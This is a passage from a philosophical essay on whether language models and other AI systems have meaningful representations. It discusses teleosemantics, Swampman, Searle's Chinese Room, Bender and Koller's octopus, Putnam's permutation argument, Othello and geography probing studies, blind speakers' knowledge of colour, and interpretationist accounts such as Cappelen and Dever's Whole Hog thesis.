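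Only some flying is predication. Cappelen and Dever propose that a mental act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. The wasp's flight leads it to look for sugar. The flight is still predication if a gust of wind then blows the wasp away, because it counts as predication by virtue of what it is supposed to do.

For SmartCredit, the corresponding act would be whatever connects the score to Lucie's file. That act describes Lucie as a high risk if its function is to make somebody treat her as one. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of this function: the designers' intentions, something like the system's own survival, or the joint goals of the system and its users. They don't choose among them, but suggest preferring whichever would let people learn most from the output.

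Survival seems the least promising of these. A bank may keep a program because it is cheap, and a company may keep a chatbot because it flatters its users, but that does not make their outputs about cost or flattery. The joint goals of the bank and the program fit better, because SmartCredit only produces a number and the bank refuses the mortgage, whereas the wasp acts on its own sorting. But then the output is about Lucie only because the bank uses it to make decisions about her, so this part of its content again depends on people.

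A person may also predicate a property of something without claiming that it has that property. Soames points out that someone can imagine a white ball as red, and so predicate red of it, without committing herself to its being red. Hanks thinks predication already involves commitment. If Soames is right, the function of SmartCredit's score would have to include the bank taking it as true, not merely considering it as a possibility.

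### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends by name and seems to complain about the weather. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history of selection, his brain states have no content and his words aren't about the weather.

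Many people find this incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts a speech by Shakespeare's Shylock to express the intuition, asking whether Swampman doesn't also have eyes, hands and passions, and laugh when tickled. Davidson himself accepted that Swampman would mean nothing by his words at first. Papineau and others defend teleosemantics by comparing it to the discovery that water is H2O. They argue that it describes what representation is in actual creatures, and that our reactions to impossible coincidences are no better a guide to this than to chemistry.

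This reply is fair, but it works only if representation in actual creatures really does consist in selection, and the frog example shows how much remains unsettled. On Shea's version of the theory, Swampman could also acquire functions by learning from feedback, so he might soon have thoughts about the weather.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for language models. Developers train a model, M1, in the usual way. Another model, M2, receives random starting weights that happen to match M1's trained weights exactly. Such a match is extremely unlikely, since a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that M2's states represent nothing, because no training gave them functions. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them some.

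In a variation, M2 goes through pre-training only and happens to end up with the same weights that M1 reached after both stages. Coelho Mollo and Millière then credit M2 with whatever content pre-training can establish, but not with the content that M1 gained from post-training. On their view, the two models would differ in content because they were trained differently, even though their weights are identical.

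Teleosemantics can, however, give deliberate copies of the weights the same content as the original. No copy has itself gone through training, but each has its weights because training produced them in the original, just as a newborn frog has its eyes because of what eyes did for its ancestors. This helps the theory, since companies run chatbots from many copies of the same weights, and people talk to these copies all the time.

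M2's answers would be exactly as good as M1's. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account, M2 would be such a model. They can reply that training explains M1's success, while M2's is an accident. But only the setting of M2's weights is accidental. After that, M2 would answer thousands of questions about Spain correctly because of how its internal states are arranged. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that those states are about Spain will have to explain their content by that arrangement rather than by M2's history.

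## Whether relations among words are enough

If M2's states are about Spain although M2 has no history, it must be because of how those states relate to one another and to the words that M2 reads and writes. Text contains many relations among words. Language models rely on an idea from linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces this idea to work from 1954. For example, "nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital", so training gives them similar vectors. But a model can learn that two words are alike without learning what either of them means.

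Experts have disagreed about whether text alone is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language software researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

The best-known argument against this is Searle's Chinese Room. In this story, a man who understands no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He doesn't even know that the sheets of characters people pass him contain stories and questions. People also pass him questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. Searle concluded that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

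A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which characters meant "hamburger". But his ignorance may show only that he has no access to what the memorised program understands. No single brain cell in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. The story still raises the narrower question of what could connect one of the shapes with hamburgers if the rules deal only with shapes.

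In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would look up one string of characters and find only more characters to look up, without ever learning what any of them mean. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but they already spoke a language and knew what people tend to write about.

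Harnad's solution was to tie some words to the senses. Somebody who can recognise horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra from the definition "a zebra is a horse with stripes". On this view, relations among words can give many other words meaning, but only once some words already have it.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this line of thought to language models. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and the communicative intentions that people use them to convey:

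M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intentions, and M contains the pairs that go together. Since intentions concern things outside language, Bender and Koller argue that a system exposed only to E can't learn which expressions go with which intentions. Their story about an octopus is meant to make this vivid:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable.
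2. An octopus called O taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies.
3. O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk, where replies need only fit the conversation.
4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know which things are coconuts or ropes. But B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied.
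5. A bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help her.

Bender and Koller say that O's replies made sense only because A made sense of them.

The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about performance, and the prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't help, because people keep saying new things and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. They underestimated how well a network could generalise from its training text.

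The claim about meaning still holds despite this, since O still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on English text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair, but argue that this is because the training data lacks the link between words and things.

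Their conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, because they allow that captioned pictures, or tests that show what a piece of code does when it runs, could supply some of the missing meaning. The argument doesn't apply directly to the leading chatbots, which developers now train on images as well as text.

A learner that sees only one half of a relation may also still be able to recover the other half. In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained software to translate between languages using separate texts in each and no translated sentences. Bender and Koller concede that such systems would seem to contradict them if they became as accurate as ordinary translation software. They suggest that one might then have to say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

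### Postage stamps and conceptual roles

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the octopus story assumes that words get their meaning by referring to things. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist, and they understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it.

Piantadosi and Hill think that meaning consists largely of conceptual roles. A concept's role is the pattern of its relations to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, and intelligent ants might use scents. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it, so the concept depends on those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could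 buy stamps with them. The meaning of "force" in the equation f = m·a also seems to consist largely of its conceptual role. Few people can say what a force ultimately is, but they know how it relates to mass and acceleration.

A network could learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to a mathematical result showing that measurements of one changing quantity can sometimes reveal the full pattern of a system that has several. Text might similarly be a partial record of human thought from which a network can recover some of that thought. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that text meets the result's conditions.

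On this view, knowing how developers trained a network doesn't tell us what it means by its words. To find that out, we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have the full human meanings. The octopus has only part of the concept of a coconut because it doesn't know how coconuts look, but people also had only part of the concept of water before they knew it was H2O.

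The examples show that meaning involves more than reference, but they don't show that a word like "coconut" can have meaning without referring to anything. Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference can't determine the concept of a stamp because you can't have considered every possible stamp. But a word can refer to things nobody has considered, as "elephant" refers to elephants not yet born. The role of a stamp also includes buying it and sticking it to an envelope, which are actions involving things rather than relations among words.

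### One structure, many worlds

The theory looks strongest for logical words. Perhaps someone means "and" by a word if she is prepared to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that many things besides thoughts fit this pattern. An electronic component called an AND-gate gives the output 1 only when both its inputs are 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
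|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The digits could stand for high and low voltage, or for lamps that are on and off. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that this pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if the things it joins already mean something. The same gate can compute either "and" or "or", depending on which digit stands for true. If 1 stands for true, the output is true only when both inputs are, while if 0 stands for true, the output is true whenever at least one input is.

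The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any list of pairs counts as a relation, we can find any structure in any collection with enough members. If we knew only the world's structure, we would then know almost nothing except how many things it contains.

Hilary Putnam later turned a similar idea into an argument about reference. Suppose a language has three names and one relation, and its speakers accept three sentences. On a new reading, "Oslo" refers to Madrid, "Madrid" refers to Lisbon, and "Lisbon" refers to Oslo. "Is north of" also changes, and now holds only of the pairs Madrid and Lisbon, Lisbon and Oslo, and Madrid and Oslo.

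| Sentence | Pair on the usual reading | Pair on the new reading |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is north of Madrid | Oslo, Madrid | Madrid, Lisbon |
| Madrid is north of Lisbon | Madrid, Lisbon | Lisbon, Oslo |
| Oslo is north of Lisbon | Oslo, Lisbon | Madrid, Oslo |

All three sentences are still true, and reversing any of them still makes it false. The third also still follows from the first two, because the relation is transitive on both readings. The method works for any number of names and relations. If p is the rule that swaps the things, a new relation R* replaces each relation R, and R* holds between p(x) and p(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. So no pattern of accepted sentences and inferences can show which reading is right.

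This threatens theories of human meaning just as much. Lucie's concepts are also related to one another, and we could swap what they refer to in the same way without changing any of her reasoning. It wouldn't help her to say that by "Madrid" she means the city that caused her to use the word, because that is just another sentence, and Putnam would reinterpret "caused" as well.

Philosophers have offered several replies, all of which rely on something besides relations among words. David Lewis argued that words tend to refer to natural groupings, and being north of something is much more natural than appearing on an arbitrary list of pairs. Others reply that causes connect Lucie's word to Madrid, whether or not she can describe them. Defenders of conceptual roles can extend the roles to include perception and action, so that the role of "coconut" includes recognising coconuts and opening them.

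However, linking a few words to the world may settle much of what the others refer to. If "is north of" refers to the actual relation of being north of, only the usual way of matching the three names to the three cities makes all three sentences true. Piantadosi and Hill cite the experiment in which GPT-3 worked out colour codes from a few examples as a sign that models already have the right relations and need only a few such links. So it is worth finding out how closely the relations inside a network match those in the world.

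### The board inside an Othello network

Board games suit this purpose because their "world" is small enough to check. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps the opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs change colour, so the position depends on the moves in a complicated way.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the early experiment that produced the network with an internal record of the Othello board. The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "A4", and gave it no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. They also trained a network on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves,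 leaving out every game that began with the fourth. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

The researchers used a probe, a small separate program trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, whereas probes of a network with random weights were wrong about a quarter of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a much simpler probe was enough if it labelled pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. It was right about 99.6 per cent of the time with those labels, against 75 per cent with black and white.

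A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity so that the probe would detect a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves suited the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the best evidence, because the network can't have learned suitable moves for them from its training games.

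*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe could read the Othello board even from a single-layer network. But according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), shallow networks do not use this information to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state behind the data. A shallow network seems to meet this definition without using its information about the board, so the definition is too weak to settle whether the network represents anything.

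Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They recovered the board layout from the models with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. But even a network that uses its representation of the board may not use it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, their network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole position. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show the network has a representation that plays a role in predicting moves, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't show that the network understands anything.

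Othello also provides a real case of Putnam's problem. If you rotate the board 180 degrees, the opening position looks the same and every legal game is still legal. So nothing in the games determines whether "A4" refers to its usual square or to H5, the square opposite. Lewis's reply doesn't help, because both readings are equally natural. "A4" refers to its usual square because people labelled the board that way.

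### Maps and dates inside language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world. They trained a simple probe to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from a model's activity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the probe scored 0.91 for the largest model. The same method scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City.

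Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a model might record only which country a place is in, and that the probe might learn where each country lies during its own training. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. On their measure of error, where random guessing gives 0.5, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing places in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geography.

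*World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests that much of this map comes from which words occur together. It repeats such tests with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it. These vectors also predicted coordinates and years of death. The language models did better on several tasks, but where the advantage could be examined, it lay mostly in getting the right country or century rather than in ordering things within one. Models that relied on vocabulary would show this pattern, since places in the same country share a language and institutions.

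*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. How often two place names or two dates occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are. Training on such text arranges a model's representations of places on a curved sheet, historical dates along a curve and months in a circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) presents a probe that searches for such curved shapes and uses it to recover the release dates of songs, books and films from a Llama-2 model.

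These "maps" can reflect real geography even if, as a sceptic could say, they are only word statistics, because people who write about one town tend to mention its neighbours. You could draw a rough map of medieval France by counting which towns appear together in letters, and it would still be a map of France. The findings do more to weaken the claim that successful probes reveal something deeper than relations among words. They leave Piantadosi and Hill's view largely intact, since it holds that meaning comes from such relations.

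Researchers still have to show that a model uses what they decode. *Before the Choice* (November 2026) concerns signals about moves or continuations that a model could have chosen but didn't. A decoder might find them because the model encodes how its environment works, because the model is calculating the consequences at that moment, or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct them. More than one of these can be true.

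Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the prompt. Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues argued that a model may be unable to use representations it has formed from the text in its prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a few worked examples can get a model to use them. If so, a representation that appears unused in one experiment may be used in another.

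### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

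They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on the scale where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers reasoned that how a network generalises from a few examples shows what it has already learned. Even when given examples from our own solar system, the network predicted forces poorly. In a larger test, they used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For the network's forces in one sample of galaxies, that formula was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The software found a different formula for each of the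 five samples. For a comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should treat those lists alike when it learns a new task. On a scale where 1 means always treating them alike, a network of the type used in chatbots scored 0.70, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Other types of network improved with training but reached only 0.56 to 0.68. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of next moves.

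This is compatible with the earlier interventions. A network's record of the board can control its moves without being very useful for other tasks. The record seems to contain enough of the board for the original task, and training did not reward the network for learning more.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure with orbits partly on how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used exact coordinates and added noise during training. When the network could use only the two previous positions, a probe recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. When it could use the previous 100, the score for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered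 the dimensions of the ellipse with a score of 0.998. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, and its representation of the orbit was closer to Kepler's.

This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the Newtonian network would apply the force to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. Both groups also used fairly small networks trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot's training text includes Newton's laws in plain English.

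Failing to learn the law of gravity doesn't make a network's outputs meaningless. Kepler didn't know Newton's law, but his writing about Mars was still about Mars. A network that lacks the law may have a poor conceptual role for "force" and still produce outputs about the positions of planets. The experiment does show that excellent predictions don't guarantee that a network's internal relations match the ones a physicist would look for.

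### What people born blind know about colour

Blind people offer a human comparison, because they learn much of what they know about colours and appearances from language. John Locke told of a blind man who said he finally understood that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that nobody could get the idea of a colour from words alone.

Blind people learn more from words than this suggests. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a girl blind from early infancy who used "look" and "see" sensibly. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. When they told her she could touch something but not look at it, she tapped it without exploring it. She had adapted "look" to mean exploring with her hands.

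In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and a group of sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially about everything except colour. This is surprising if blind people simply remember descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

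In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about invented objects that they could never have heard described. So the blind adults had learned more from language about how colour works than about the colours of particular things.

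Brain scans suggest that sighted people have an additional source of knowledge about colour. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2020) studied what blind and sighted people know about the colours of fruit and vegetables. They found this knowledge in a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe in both groups, but only sighted people also had it in an area involved in seeing colour.

The word "yellow" isn't meaningless when a blind person says it, so a speaker doesn't need to have perceived a property to talk about it. This counts against the strictest demand for grounding in the senses. But a blind person's concepts are connected to the world in many other ways. She can hold a banana, smell it and ask a friend whether it is ripe, and this may be what links her word "yellow" to the world. A model trained only on text has none of these connections. The comparison therefore supports the idea that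 a few connections to the world can support the meaning of many words, but it doesn't show that words can have meaning without any.

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested how much of this structure language models recover. They used about 4,400 words that thousands of people had rated on features such as how pleasant they were, how strongly people experienced them through sight or smell, and how much they involved the hands or feet. They then asked the models for the same ratings. The models' ratings matched people's best on features that had little to do with the senses or the body, less well on sensory features, and worst on movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, were closer to people on visual features than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text.

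The comparison can't isolate the effect of visual training, because GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways. All four models are also now old. Ratings are indirect evidence, since a model could have a rich concept of a flower and still be bad at scoring its smell out of five. But the results fit what one would expect from learning from text. People often write that bananas are yellow but seldom describe how their fingers move when they peel one. A model therefore has many more chances to learn the color from text than a blind person gets from conversation.

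## Meaning as the best interpretation of behaviour

Lucie's friends have never examined her brain, and few of them could say how she learned the word "mortgage". They know what she means by it because one interpretation of her makes good sense of what she says and does. Philosophers called interpretationists use interpretation to explain what meaning is, as well as how we discover it. In their view, to believe something, or to mean something by a word, is to be a system that the best interpretation describes that way. A neural network could then have beliefs and mean things too, whatever it is made of.

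### Working out what Karl means

In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson called this radical interpretation. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson let the interpreter use only the stranger's behaviour. Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about his brain.

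The main difficulty is that you need to know what Karl believes to tell what his words mean, and the reverse. Suppose he speaks an unknown language and you watch him leave home on twenty mornings, eight of them rainy. On seven of the rainy mornings he says "talu" and takes an umbrella. On the eighth his curtains are closed, and he does neither. He also says "talu" and takes an umbrella on one dry morning, when a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting his window. If he says "talu" whenever he believes what it means, you could read it in at least three ways:

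| "Talu" means | What this implies about Karl |
|---|---|
| It is raining | He wants to stay dry, and he is wrong about the weather on two mornings, both times for an obvious reason |
| It is dry | He is wrong about the weather on eighteen mornings and carries an umbrella for no clear purpose |
| Water is hitting the window | He is right every time he says it, but this doesn't explain the umbrella |

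Davidson's principle of charity favours interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right and reasonable. It rules out the second reading. On the third reading, Karl is right slightly more often than on the first, but his actions make less sense. If you show him the sprinkler and he puts the umbrella back, the first reading becomes even more plausible. You have then worked out a meaning, a belief and a desire together, though no single observation established any of them.

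Daniel Dennett's version of the idea is the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its calculations, but you can often guess it by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) states the condition more exactly, defining a system's desires as the goals that its actions promote and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

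A chatbot's behaviour doesn't always support a single interpretation. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as somebody with that belief would. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An interpreter could say that the model has a patchy belief, or that it has no belief and only a few new habits of speech. Dennett would probably not insist that one of these must be correct.

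### Knowledge instead of truth

Charity goes wrong if it means interpreting a person so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true. Cappelen and Dever discuss an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which Alex sees Bea and forms beliefs about her. Suppose, for illustration, that he has ten. Two are true, such as that her coat is green, and he has them because he can see her. He bases the other eight on a silly theory about faces. They are all false of Bea but happen to be true of Ceres, a woman Alex has never seen or heard of.

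If the best interpretation is the one that makes the most beliefs true, Alex's beliefs are about Ceres, since eight of them are true of her and only two are true of Bea. This is absurd, because he is looking at Bea. Williamson proposes maximising knowledge instead of truth. Alex knows that Bea's coat is green, but he knows nothing about Ceres, because his beliefs match her only by luck. Knowledge requires some real connection with the thing known, so this proposal brings back the causal links that a count of true beliefs leaves out.

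The proposal is harder to apply to SmartCredit because it isn't clear that SmartCredit knows anything, so Cappelen and Dever consider the interpreter's knowledge. They use it to choose between theories of meaning as well as between readings of a single output. If the programmer's wishes determined meaning, the altered SkinVision's outputs would be claims about murder, and nobody would learn anything from them. If training determines meaning, the outputs are about moles, and doctors can learn a lot from them. Cappelen and Dever prefer the second theory because it gives interpreters more knowledge. They would use the same test to settle the remaining details, such as whether the choice of scoring rule affects what an output means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give chatbot users similar advice, but they don't think that following it reveals what the words mean.

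The test doesn't always pick out the meaning one would expect. Suppose again that the skin network's positive result means "melanoma or ink", so that many of its mistakes count as correct. A doctor can see for herself whether there is ink, and if there is none, she can conclude that the patient has melanoma. So this reading gives her at least as much knowledge as the natural reading, "melanoma".

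Cappelen and Dever can reply that a theory that always excused mistakes would serve interpreters badly in the long run, because engineers would have nothing to correct. This is plausible, but the answer then depends on a guess about which theory would be most useful across all the systems people might build.

### Which economy is slowing down?

If interpreters' knowledge helps determine meaning, an output's meaning may change with what people want to know. Cappelen and Dever discuss this consequence using a system whose reports could be about the economy of the United States or of California. Suppose the two economies rose and fell together throughout the training data, and the system now outputs "slowing". Officials in Washington would learn more if the output were about the whole country, while officials in Sacramento would learn more if it were about California.

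This is less strange than it sounds. "It is raining" is about different places in different conversations, and Dennett's coin detector came to detect a different coin when its owners took it to Panama. The users' interests also can't make the output mean just anything. They couldn't make it about Norway's economy, because nobody could learn about Norway from it.

But a forecast must be able to turn out wrong. Suppose the national economy speeds up while California's slows down. Officials in Washington who relied on the forecast of a slowdown shouldn't be able to make it true by deciding afterwards that they were interested in California all along. Considering only the interests people had when the system produced the output could prevent this. Then the same output, read on the same morning, would be false for officials in Washington and true for officials in Sacramento.

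Both groups could ask a human forecaster which economy she had in mind, and most people would think her answer reported a fact that didn't depend on the groups' interests. The forecasting system may have nothing in mind, so the comparison with people fails here unless the system's training separates the two economies.

### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever's later book, *Going Whole Hog*, asks directly what chatbots can do. It defends the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. It deliberately leaves consciousness aside. Cappelen and Dever argue as follows:

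1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. For example, it can tell you that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about the topic, and whatever it knows, it also believes.
4. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.
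5. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever base the first step on observation. A biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and Mandarin speakers can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her, without a theory of language. For sceptics, Cappelen and Dever add the argument that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, with a success rate they would put well above 99 per cent, since people hardly ever attribute beliefs to pavements or refrigerators. The argument's other premise is that people all over the world say that chatbots understand, answer and suggest.

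This argument doesn't depend on interpretationism, because Cappelen and Dever treat talking like a person as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. They think Searle's Chinese Room and Bender and Koller's octopus likewise show only what everybody already knew, that the evidence could mislead us.

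The way people talk is weak evidence by itself. Stone and Stojnić note that people also say that a test or a search "found" something, without believing that tests have minds. A more serious objection is that developers trained chatbots to write like people. Behaviour is good evidence of a mind only if it would be much less likely without one. Suppose, using invented figures, that anything that understands English converses like a person 99 per cent of the time, and that other things do so 1 per cent of the time. Humanlike conversation is then 99 times as likely from something that understands English as from something that doesn't. If training to imitate people raises the second figure to 66 per cent, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Imitation can therefore weaken the evidence for a mind without proving that the mind is absent.

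Cappelen and Dever discuss an early chatbot, ELIZA, which used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. They say it fooled people only briefly. In one exchange, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the conversation ridiculous after four of its sentences. People have talked to current chatbots for far longer without changing their minds. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. Unlike ELIZA, current chatbots are trained on vast amounts of human text, and developers have optimised them for conversation, so a longer conversation is a weaker test of them.

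An observer who trusted appearances would have wrongly judged that ChatGPT had read Amanda Guinzburg's essays. Yet Cappelen and Dever say anyone can observe that ChatGPT will read over your work and suggest improvements. They can fairly reply that Guinzburg learned the truth by continuing the conversation. They also argue that failures don't show the absence of a mind, since children make things up too.

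The objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. A chatbot could easily have learned to write "I am reading every word" by imitating people who wrote such things. It is much harder to explain by imitation how it can find a mistake in a program nobody has seen before. So there is a better case for crediting chatbots with knowledge than for believing what they write about themselves.

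Stone and Stojnić ask what ChatGPT's intentions could consist in, given what is known about how it works. Philosophers often say that an intention, unlike a mere preference, involves commitment. Once Sita intends to take the F train, she stops comparing routes and plans around taking that train. Stone and Stojnić doubt that training a chatbot to write replies that raters prefer commits it to any outcome. It is even less clear what in such training could correspond to Anne's intentions towards her flatmate.

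Cappelen and Dever could answer that nobody can say what intentions are in the brain either, and that people attributed them successfully long before neuroscience. That is a good reply to anyone who demands a theory before looking at the evidence. But Stone and Stojnić have looked at how chatbots work and found reasons for doubt, which Cappelen and Dever need to outweigh.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

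Even for people, the best interpretation may not be unique. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "attached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts attached to one another. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

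The linguist could point first at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word means the whole animal, but only if the linguist translates the speaker's word for "same" as "is the same as". If the linguist translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", a yes also fits the view that "gavagai" means a part of the animal. Quine argued that two complete translations could disagree with each other even though both fit everything speakers say and do, and that there would be no fact about which was correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and he thought it applied to your neighbour's English as much as to a foreign language.

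Anyone who uses this argument against ChatGPT therefore also has to apply it to Lucie, or identify something that settles the meaning of her words and that ChatGPT lacks. Her contact with rabbits may not be enough, since whenever she met a rabbit she also met its parts. Chalmers reports that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave meaning indeterminate in this way. Theories based on the information the states carry do better with perception but have trouble with abstract concepts such as addition.

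### Plus and quus

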